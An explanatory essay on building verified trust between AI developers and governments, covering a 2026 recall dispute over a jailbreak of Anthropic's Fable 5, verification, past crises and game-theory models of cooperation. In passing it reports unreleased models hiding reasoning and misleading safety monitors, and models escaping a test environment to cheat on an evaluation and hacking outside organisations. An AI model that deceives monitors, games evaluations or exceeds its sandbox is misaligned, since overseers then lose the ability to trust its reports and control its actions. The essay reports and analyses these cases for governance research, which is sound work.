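# Building verified trust between AI developers and governments before a crisis

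## Who has to trust whom, and about what

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models know things about them that outsiders don't, and governments have to make decisions that depend on that knowledge. Governments hold intelligence and legal powers that the companies cannot inspect, and rival governments hide their AI work from one another. Verified trust means relying on another party based partly on its record and partly on checks it cannot easily fake. Most of the ideas behind it come from game theory, arms control and computer security. Since 2024, developers and governments have been trying some of them, with mixed results.

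A dispute in June 2026 shows the difficulty. On June 9, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to everyone. The underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the public release depended on the claim that Fable's safeguards would keep attackers away from that ability. As evidence, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, a British government institute, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

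Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order included no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received the government's evidence only verbally.

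The controls lasted until June 30. While they were in force, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company found that several weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

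If that account is right, the US government pulled a product from hundreds of millions of people over something that older models could already do. But officials could not have known this on the Friday without running the comparison themselves, and they had good reason not to rely solely on the word of a company whose flagship product was at stake. No one had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, either. Anthropic conceded this, writing that governments "have no agreed-upon standard for when to act."

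Brundage, Avin and colleagues described this problem before the dispute began, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They argued that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer's conduct matches its stated principles, so developers should make verifiable claims, precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. They proposed ways to support such claims with institutions (such as outside auditors), software and hardware.

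### Models, training runs, chips and data centres

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the file has the model, which is why developers worry about theft. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights. Computers feed the model huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations in parallel, and a data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips with their power supply and cooling.

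Some of these things are easier to observe than others. A thief can carry weights away on a few disks, and a training run leaves little outward sign of what the model is learning. But a large data centre is hard to hide, and chips are physical goods that somebody has to manufacture and ship. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, which makes hardware easier to govern, at least in principle, than data, software or talent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats chips as the foundation of AI development for similar reasons and discusses how to track where they are.

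### Four relationships

A developer's home government has legal authority over it. The claim that matters between them, as in the Fable case, is that a model is safe enough to release. The company holds most of the evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, summarising an investigation by the news site Axios in November 2026, describes unreleased models at the two companies that hid their reasoning in safety tests or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before the public gets it, gives the government more evidence about the models a company hands over, but little about those it keeps internal.

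The government has its own secrets. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of June 2, told agencies to set up a classified process for deciding which models have cyber abilities serious enough to need special handling. Agencies finished the accompanying voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it. Developers therefore have to trust officials to apply their threshold fairly, and outsiders cannot read the rules.

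A foreign government is in a weaker position. People in Britain use American models, but British ministers have no say over how an American company trains them. They need to know whether a model on sale in their country is as safe as its maker says, and the developer holds the evidence, perhaps along with Washington. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's testing body, took part in the attacks on Fable's safeguards before the June launch. By late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A foreign government also depends on a party it never chose to deal with, since the June order cut off users in every country at once.

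The claims between rival governments are larger. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the examples of a state claiming that it is not using its civilian computing for military purposes, or that it is not building a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Only the state that controls the data centres can show that such claims are true, and it has reason to refuse even when it is innocent, because whatever it reveals may expose weak points in its industry or armed forces. However, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could check compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They were much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons.

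Competing developers need to know whether the others are really holding back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI had stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, also citing safety. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the heads of both companies pointed to their own pauses when they called for tighter rules.

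A rival can confirm half of this by watching the market, since everyone can see whether OpenAI has shipped a model. But only Anthropic can document whether it used its chips in December for something other than its next model. Both firms would gain from mutual restraint because, as Harack notes, one company's disaster could endanger the whole industry, but a firm that holds back alone may fall behind.

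### What the words mean

Trust is one party's belief that another would rather keep cooperating than exploit its cooperation, a definition close to the one E-International Relations quotes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. An official trusts a developer if she lets it release a model before her own testers have finished, because she expects the company to report a dangerous flaw. If she expects the report only because the fine for silence would be ruinous, she is relying on deterrence, and she should no longer expect it if the fine is removed.

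Verification means using evidence to check that a party does what it says, rather than taking its word for it. An example between states is confirming that powerful models go into wide use only after an evaluation has found their risks to international security manageable (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). In the Fable case, CAISI's own tests of the safeguards were verification, but Anthropic's report of its internal tests was not, even if it was accurate.

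Researchers call the party being examined the prover and the party checking it the verifier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, holds that an ideal scheme would demonstrate compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The verifier has secrets too. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can prepare its model to pass.

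A formal agreement is a written commitment with stated duties, such as a treaty, statute or contract, whether or not a court can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had written testing agreements with the US centre since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI had joined them. A formal agreement can be voluntary, as it is for all five companies.

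In an informal arrangement, the parties have no written duties and cooperate because they value their future dealings. Later that June, the White House asked but did not order OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect a limited rollout and that the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model." OpenAI still had clear reasons to agree, because it would need the same officials' goodwill for the model after that and had just watched Anthropic lose two products to a legal order.

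Interests partly diverge when the parties gain from cooperating but disagree about how far to cooperate, on what terms, or who should bear the burden. Neither Anthropic nor the government wanted criminals using Fable 5 to break into computers. Anthropic also agreed that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair and technically grounded process. But it objected to the threshold, arguing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. The company had financial reasons both to resist the government and to stay on good terms with it. It lost sales while the models were down, but Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have endangered its planned stock market listing.

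### Intentions, competence and continuity

People can distrust an organisation for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is doubt about its intentions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits ahead of safety. Governments attract the same suspicion. After officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, critics worried that someone might soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

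Competence is a separate matter, and incidents in 2026 suggest that it deserves at least as much attention. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's incidents. A Meta model broke into another company after a misconfigured security test gave it internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Neither company intended these break-ins. An honest developer can give its government a false assurance because it does not know what its own model has done. A government body can also fall short. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

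The third doubt is whether later leaders will honour the arrangement. CAISI began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and later renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit its own priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that one director lost the job after four days. His successor resigned within months. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, with the abbreviation CAISSI, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A developer that thinks well of every official it has met there might still hesitate to hand over secrets, because it cannot know who will hold them in two years. Companies also change.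 Anthropic, for example, listed its shares in November 2026, and its managers now have public investors to satisfy.

Brundage and colleagues cite a well-known account of trustworthiness based on benevolence, integrity and ability. It covers the first two doubts well but has no obvious place for the third, perhaps because it assumes the trusted party stays in the post.

### What counts as a crisis

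A crisis here means an event involving AI that forces governments or developers to act within hours or days, before they can gather the evidence they would normally want.

In a loss of control, an AI system does harmful things that its operator did not intend and may not notice. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The models had escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google did not disclose this until September, after a newspaper asked about it.

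Large-scale misuse means people deliberately using a capable model to cause harm. This was the fear behind the June order. Anthropic describes the worst case as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The developer may be the only one who can see how the attackers are doing it, and the government may be the only one who can warn the victims.

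The third type is a misreading, in which one state mistakes another's AI activity for an attack or preparation for one. No public case has gone that far, but one incident suggests how it could happen. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It found the tactics consistent with earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI's agents, but would not confidently attribute the attempts to them. Ottawa had little cause to suspect an act of war, since Canada and the United States are allies. If the same traffic had reached a defence ministry in Beijing from American servers, officials there would have had to judge whether it came from a stray commercial agent or a state operation. The difficulty of that judgement is a reason to have a US-China channel open beforehand.

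## Why arrangements are needed before a crisis, and why they are hard to make then

Anthropic and the US government took more than two weeks to settle the dispute over Fable 5. In a worse emergency, such as an ongoing attack on a power grid, they might have only hours, and several of the things they would need take far longer than that to build.

### What nobody can improvise

If a government hears during a crisis that a rival is running a secret data centre, officials can compare the chips they can account for with the chips that exist, but only if someone has already been tracking them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking the location of all AI chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips,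 because finding a hidden facility directly looks difficult. A count that starts during the crisis misses every chip sold earlier, and that gap closes only as the old chips wear out or become obsolete, which takes years. Testers also need earlier records, because they can't tell whether a new model is unusually dangerous without results from its predecessors.

Inspectors also need instruments that work even when someone is trying to fool them. Harack, Trager and colleagues thought that checks on data centres would take a few years of serious effort to develop, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has an appendix of methods that will work later only if research on them begins early. Some of that time is needed for engineering, and the rest for persuading both sides that an instrument gives true readings and reveals nothing else. Each side can be persuaded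 only by trying to break the instrument.

A threshold for action is quick to write down but slow to agree on, because every party works out what it would lose. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' published danger thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The paper compares this with climate negotiations, in which disagreement over where a threshold lies can block joint action.

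Legal powers depend on legislatures and treaty conferences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model text for nuclear inspections. Some AI laws already exist, such as those in the European Union and California that require serious incidents to be reported. But Mengesha and colleagues observe that these laws depend on an official who can receive a report, trace the incident's cause and contain the incident, and the laws don't identify that official.

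Preparing people also takes time. Security clearances often take months, and without one a company's engineers cannot read classified evidence against their own model. An official must also know which engineer to phone and have some reason to believe the answer. Each change of director at the US testing centre sets these relationships back. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that replacing someone in a senior post can take months to years, and that decision-makers may not learn the background fast enough once events speed up.

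### Three earlier crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, uses interviews and published research to compare the responses to three emergencies.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. When it began, central banks and finance ministries already had staff and legal powers, and regulators could meet through the G20 group of large economies and the Financial Stability Forum. Governments improvised bailouts, including America's Troubled Asset Relief Program, made the G20 their main forum for economic coordination, and turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with a stronger role in oversight. New international rules on bank capital followed, as did a scoring system that automatically subjects the most important banks to tougher supervision.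 Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that existing institutions made the response fast, but accept that its success is still disputed. Poorer countries had little say in these bodies and had to follow rules that others wrote.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files at over a third of Britain's National Health Service trusts. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and private firms quickly shared information with it through informal contacts. However, some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain, and Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier that many organisations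 had not installed. So the centre helped, but perhaps less than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. Britain later centralised its cyber emergency response. Little changed internationally, which they attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures.

When COVID-19 appeared, the World Health Organization (WHO) had an emergency committee and the authority to declare an international emergency, which it did in January 2020. But it could not compel governments to act, and its members had already weakened it. Countries chose different policies, from Sweden's voluntary measures to China's mass quarantines, and competed for vaccines. Many governments built new channels between scientists and ministers during the pandemic, but only within their own countries. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. The Pandemic Agreement that states adopted afterwards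 leaves important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, either non-binding or missing.

Mengesha and colleagues cite the Chatham House paper as showing that the response networks in these cases formed during the crises rather than before them. That is a poor summary, because the paper's main lesson is that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones.

We cannot tell from three cases how much the preparation mattered by itself. In 2008 every major economy suffered at once and experts understood how the trouble was spreading, either of which would have made cooperation easier. The WHO's record also shows that an institution can exist for decades and still lack the authority it needs. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the least cooperation in crises with a disputed origin, distrusted experts and an obvious party to blame. A crisis in which an American model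 escaped and damaged Chinese hospitals could easily have all of these features.

### A pilot study of what governments would need

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, where expert forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. In a pilot study finished in August 2026, they asked which abilities a government would need across many different crises, regardless of how likely each was.

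They considered four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biology and in cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Loss-of-control scenarios, for example, varied in whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. The grid is meant to keep planners from listing only variations of a danger they already fear. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 were about terrorism.

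The team then listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judged whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its likely benefit and harm. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65, and judged that governments could not generally improvise 12 of those. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a government lacking any one of them might fail. Biological and cyber threats looked easier to handle at short notice because governments already have some systems for dealing with them.

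Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules the team tried for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis at tolerable cost. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

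The exact ranking deserves little weight. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and they call the collection underpowered and treat the ranking as tentative. The result is also partly built into the method, since almost any crisis requires officials to coordinate and most of the rules reward capabilities that help in many scenarios. The exception may be more useful to planners, since good coordination won't stop a rogue system unless somebody can switch it off. Even with weak evidence, the researchers' first recommendations are worth following because they take little effort. They are to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check which contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators actually exist.

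### Sign now, draft now or hold back

Some researchers want governments to make binding agreements as soon as possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and independently check each other's compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews ways to attract more signatories, such as trade benefits and a joint research laboratory. The main argument for haste is that inspection takes years to set up. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even superintelligent advisers might not speed up treaty negotiations much.

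The financial crisis partly supports the case for making arrangements in advance. Existing institutions mattered, but they were mostly forums for meeting and bodies with domestic powers, and much of the binding regulation came afterwards. The crisis is therefore weaker evidence for a treaty under which rivals would limit their most valuable technology before anything has gone wrong.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States and China would sign a treaty. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. A severe crisis might briefly change both calculations. They therefore want governments to keep draft agreements ready, with the core duties settled and optional parts to suit the emergency. They also want governments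 to give AI safety institutes formal crisis duties, write emergency powers with defined triggers, and open diplomatic back-channels. They call this approach "explicitly second-best."

The paper's example of a ready-made draft is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. The United States led the drafting of a full text years before other governments supported it. This shows that a draft can save time. But Kigali amended the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that was almost thirty years old and had working institutions, and no sudden disaster prompted it. The example therefore supports signing something early at least as much as it supports waiting. COVID-19 is a harder problem for the plan, as the paper acknowledges, because it showed that a terrible crisis can pass without producing a strong agreement. The British and American testing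 bodies that the plan relies on have also weakened since March.

A more sceptical view is that early agreements may lock in the wrong rules or reassure people who should stay worried. British pandemic planning is good evidence for this. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms.

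*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how the same thing could happen with AI. In its economic model, two rival powers pause AI development while one is six months ahead. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, so a rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year looks adequate. But both sides' computing power keeps growing during the pause, and a follower that started cheating a year in would need only 8.6 months. Inspectors who caught it ten months after it started would meet the agreed standard but be too late.

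An agreement can allow for some of this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Both provisions have drawbacks. Developers who expect the limits to lapse may spend the period preparing to race, and signatories may dispute a withdrawal, as the United Nations still disputes North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

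The sceptical argument applies much more strongly to some preparations than to others. A numerical limit on training could be badly wrong within a year. Chip records, security-cleared staff and tested instruments would be useful under many different rules, and they take the longest to put in place. Governments can reasonably start on these before they settle a treaty's terms, and set review dates for any numerical limits.

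### How a lead changes the incentive to sign

Rivals may also find it easier to agree before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. The argument assumes that states dislike enormous gambles and that the promise can bind a winner that would rather break it. The second assumption seems much harder to satisfy.

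Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* models a related effect. It extends work by Na and Shin on three countries deciding whether to join a pollution treaty. Each country benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own, and members make the cuts that are best for them as a group. For example, the countries might value each unit of cuts at 1, 2 and 3, with each country's cost equal to half the square of the amount it cuts. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, and the country with the least to gain gets 18 in benefits and pays 18 in costs. It would have a net gain of 10.5 if it left and the other two stayed, so it leaves.

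If nobody knows yet which country will have which value, each country expects a value of 2 and a net gain of 18 whether it stays or leaves. The model assumes that an indifferent country joins, so all three sign. The benefit of ignorance in this example depends on this assumption. Finus and Pintassilgo also find that the result needs qualifying when countries are unsure how large the total benefits are, or when they can compensate one another. Both conditions could apply to AI, so the model gives the argument only modest support.

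A state with a clear lead has less reason to sign, because it would give up a probable win for an equal share. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), its choice depends on how likely it is to win, how much it values winning and how likely the race is to end in catastrophe. Even a state with an 80% chance of winning might do better to sign if it took the danger seriously enough, and the state that is behind could offer concessions to improve the deal. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, but nobody knows how likely that makes the United States to win.

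Rivals that are nearly level may be more willing to sign an agreement, but they are harder to hold to it. The follower in Gan's main example needs a year to close a six-month gap because most of its early progress comes from borrowing the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to borrow as it catches up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can rely on its own research, and closes the same gap in 4.4 months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither side would pay for that much monitoring at the model's baseline price, but an agreement could begin at half that price.

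Gan chose the payoffs and prices for illustration and counted only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risk of admitting inspectors, so the dates could be far off. But if the direction of the result is right, rivals that are close together when they sign will need better and less resource-intensive monitoring than rivals that are far apart, and they will need it from the first day.

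## How repeated dealings build trust, and when they stop working

The countries in Gan's model need good monitoring because one successful breakout decides the contest. In most other dealings the parties meet again, and what they stand to lose later can keep them honest even when monitoring is poor. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma.

Imagine two developers that have each promised not to release a model until outsiders have tested it. If both keep the promise, each receives a payoff R. If both break it, each receives P, which is lower. A developer that breaks it alone reaches customers first and receives T, the highest payoff, while the one that waited receives S, the lowest. If they face this choice only once, each does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so both end up with P instead of R.

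In a repeated game they face the same choice again and again. Suppose each developer keeps its promise until it discovers a violation and never cooperates after that, and that a violation in any round comes to light with probability q. Cheating once gains a developer T − R now. With probability q, it also costs R − P in every later round. The discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one, so those later losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay if T − R is no larger than q times that amount, which rearranges to:

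δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)]

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, each round lasts a year, and the parties detect every violation, cooperation can last when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If they detect only a quarter of violations, the threshold rises to 0.8. Parties that care about next year almost as much as this one are well above both thresholds. With a discount factor of 0.95, they could cooperate while detecting only a little over 5% of violations.

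### When the next round may never come

If there is also a 30% chance each year that one side gains a decisive lead and the relationship ends, future cooperation is worth less, and the discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. That is still above the 0.5 needed for cooperation to survive when every violation is detected, but below the 0.8 needed when only a quarter are. To sustain cooperation, the parties would have to detect just over half of all violations, roughly ten times the share needed without this risk.

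Even this is generous, because it assumes that cheating doesn't affect who gains the lead. A country that secretly trains models during a pause is presumably trying to get ahead.

The example is a mild case of the last-round problem. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can lose anything later by cheating, so both cheat. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this if another round is likely enough. Even with a known ending, cooperation can sometimes last for a while. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) summarises a classic result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues. If each player thinks the other might be someone who always returns good behaviour, selfish players have a reason to do the same until the end is near.

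A decisive lead is harder to handle than a random ending because the side about to gain it may see it coming. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival. States usually hold one another to promises through later dealings, but that works only if the injured state can still respond. An aggressive government could therefore show restraint until it had the lead and then abandon it. A sincere government might be replaced, or might change its mind once it had so much power. Patell and Guest still see some hope for reassurance, because they doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone such a lead, and because a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs reassurance only for those years.

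If there may be no later round, the parties have to catch cheating early enough to respond in the current one. In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from the race that follows if its cheating is caught in time. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and cutting that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring.

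As the time needed to catch up shrinks, the agreement requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, that monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If each country also does safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. These dates are illustrative and would change with different payoffs, but the problem would largely remain unless monitoring became cheaper.

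In both Gan's game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cheating remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible, because each side will cheat if it expects the other to. Cooperation can therefore last under the conditions above, but whether it begins depends on what the parties believe about each other.

### How much trust cooperation needs

The developers in the first example don't have to trust each other in the sense used here, because each cooperates for fear of losing later rounds. Andrew Kydd instead starts with a party that would rather cooperate than exploit its partner, so R is greater than T, but that hesitates because it can't tell whether its partner has the same preference.

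Let p be its belief that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating gives it pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting gives it pT + (1 − p)P. It should cooperate if:

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses payoffs of R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1 for a party of this kind. With these payoffs, the party needs to be at least 50% confident that the other side will cooperate before it does so itself. If it can limit its loss from betrayal to S = −0.25, 20% is enough. A developer can limit its loss by letting government testers use a model on the company's own computers while keeping the weights to itself. If the testers are careless, it loses much less than if it had given them the weights.

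Cooperation requires trust on both sides. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) analyse a similar game in which the two sides choose simultaneously and each knows how much the other trusts it. If either has too little trust, both defect. A government with an excellent reputation may therefore still end up in conflict with a developer it distrusts. The government expects the developer to defect, so it defects to protect itself, and the developer expects this and defects too.

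### What a costly signal is worth

A party can earn trust by doing something that an untrustworthy party would be more reluctant to do. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that this can work if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a developer is trustworthy. The developer then delays a profitable release so that the officials' testers can finish. A trustworthy developer would always do this, and an untrustworthy one would do it 40% of the time to make a good impression. Out of 100 such developers, all 30 trustworthy ones would delay, and so would 28 of the other 70. The officials should therefore raise their estimate to 30/58, or about 52%.

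That is just above the 50% needed in the example with the larger loss, so one delay would persuade them to cooperate. But if untrustworthy developers imitated the delay half the time, the probability would reach only 46%, which is too low to persuade them.

A second delay might add much less than the first. If the chance of imitation were 40% each time, regardless of earlier delays, two delays would raise the officials' confidence to 73%. But a developer that faked the first delay will probably fake the second too, since it has the same motive and has already made part of the sacrifice. If every imitator does so, the officials learn nothing from the second delay, and their confidence should stay at 52%. They would learn more from a different sacrifice, or from one that would be considerably harder for an imitator to make.

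### Starting small

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War break the deadlock by making concessions first. It would announce a series of small steps, carry them out on schedule, and invite the other side to respond in kind. No step would leave it unable to defend itself. If the other side reciprocated, later steps could be larger. Developers and governments could do something similar. A company might begin by promptly reporting minor security failures, and officials might reply by showing it the evidence behind their next restriction. In June, officials only described their evidence to Anthropic.

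Going first can reduce the trust that the first mover needs, even though it looks risky. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that a partner who can see the first move will answer hostility with hostility, so the first mover can't expect to gain by exploiting that partner. With Yoder and Haynes' payoffs, the first mover needs 33% confidence if its partner always reads the move correctly, compared with 50% when they choose simultaneously. The advantage shrinks as misreading becomes more common and disappears if the partner mistakes one friendly move in three for a hostile one.

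The economist Joel Watson has worked out how the stakes should rise once cooperation begins. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), partners decide together how much to put at stake, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. They begin with little at stake and increase it as the relationship survives. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that good partners can eventually cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

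An untrustworthy party can behave well while the stakes are low and cheat when they are high. Critics of Kydd's theory raise this objection about states, and it applies equally to developers. A company that hands over its weaker models for testing may hope officials will ask fewer questions about a stronger one.

Kydd replies that the test must be important enough to tempt an untrustworthy party to cheat. His game has two rounds with different stakes. A trustworthy party has the payoffs given above. An untrustworthy one has the same payoffs except that it gets 2 from exploiting its partner and 1 from mutual cooperation. If each side begins with 30% trust, an untrustworthy party prefers to cheat immediately as long as the first round is worth at least 60% of the second. If the first round is worth less, it can do better by waiting. A trustworthy party will risk cooperating if the first round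 is worth up to 150% of the second. Between these limits, each side's behavior in the first round shows whether it is trustworthy.

This answers the objection in principle, but a test worth 60% of the later stakes is not small. With only 10% trust, the test can be much smaller, but the workable range narrows to 20–25% of the later stakes. Governments are unlikely to judge the stakes that precisely.

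Watson's answer is to raise the stakes in many steps. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes a manager who gives a worker increasingly important projects. Some workers will betray her sooner or later, and if the projects grow quickly, those workers will wait for a big one. Suppose such a worker gains 1 by cooperating in the first round or 30 by betraying her, which ends the relationship, and gains in the next round count 0.95 as much. If he waits one round to betray her, he gets 1 plus 0.95 × 30 times the factor by which the stakes grow, which is more than 30 if they grow by over about 1.8%. To get him to reveal himself by betraying her in the first round, the manager must therefore raise the stakes by no more than about 1.8% before the next.

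Such a slow schedule is hard to keep to because both sides will want to skip ahead after a run of good behaviour. An untrustworthy party that expects them to skip ahead has a reason to keep behaving well until they do. Watson finds that untrustworthy partners reveal themselves faster if the parties can commit to a plan than if they can renegotiate it, which is one argument for putting the schedule in a written contract.

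Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly students, play Kydd's game for money with randomly assigned preferences. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. As Kydd predicted, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round after a first round with intermediate stakes. Kydd had also argued that initial mistrust need not prevent cooperation, but when players began with only 33% trust, such pairs still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Political leaders may behave differently, since they have more experience than students and more to lose.

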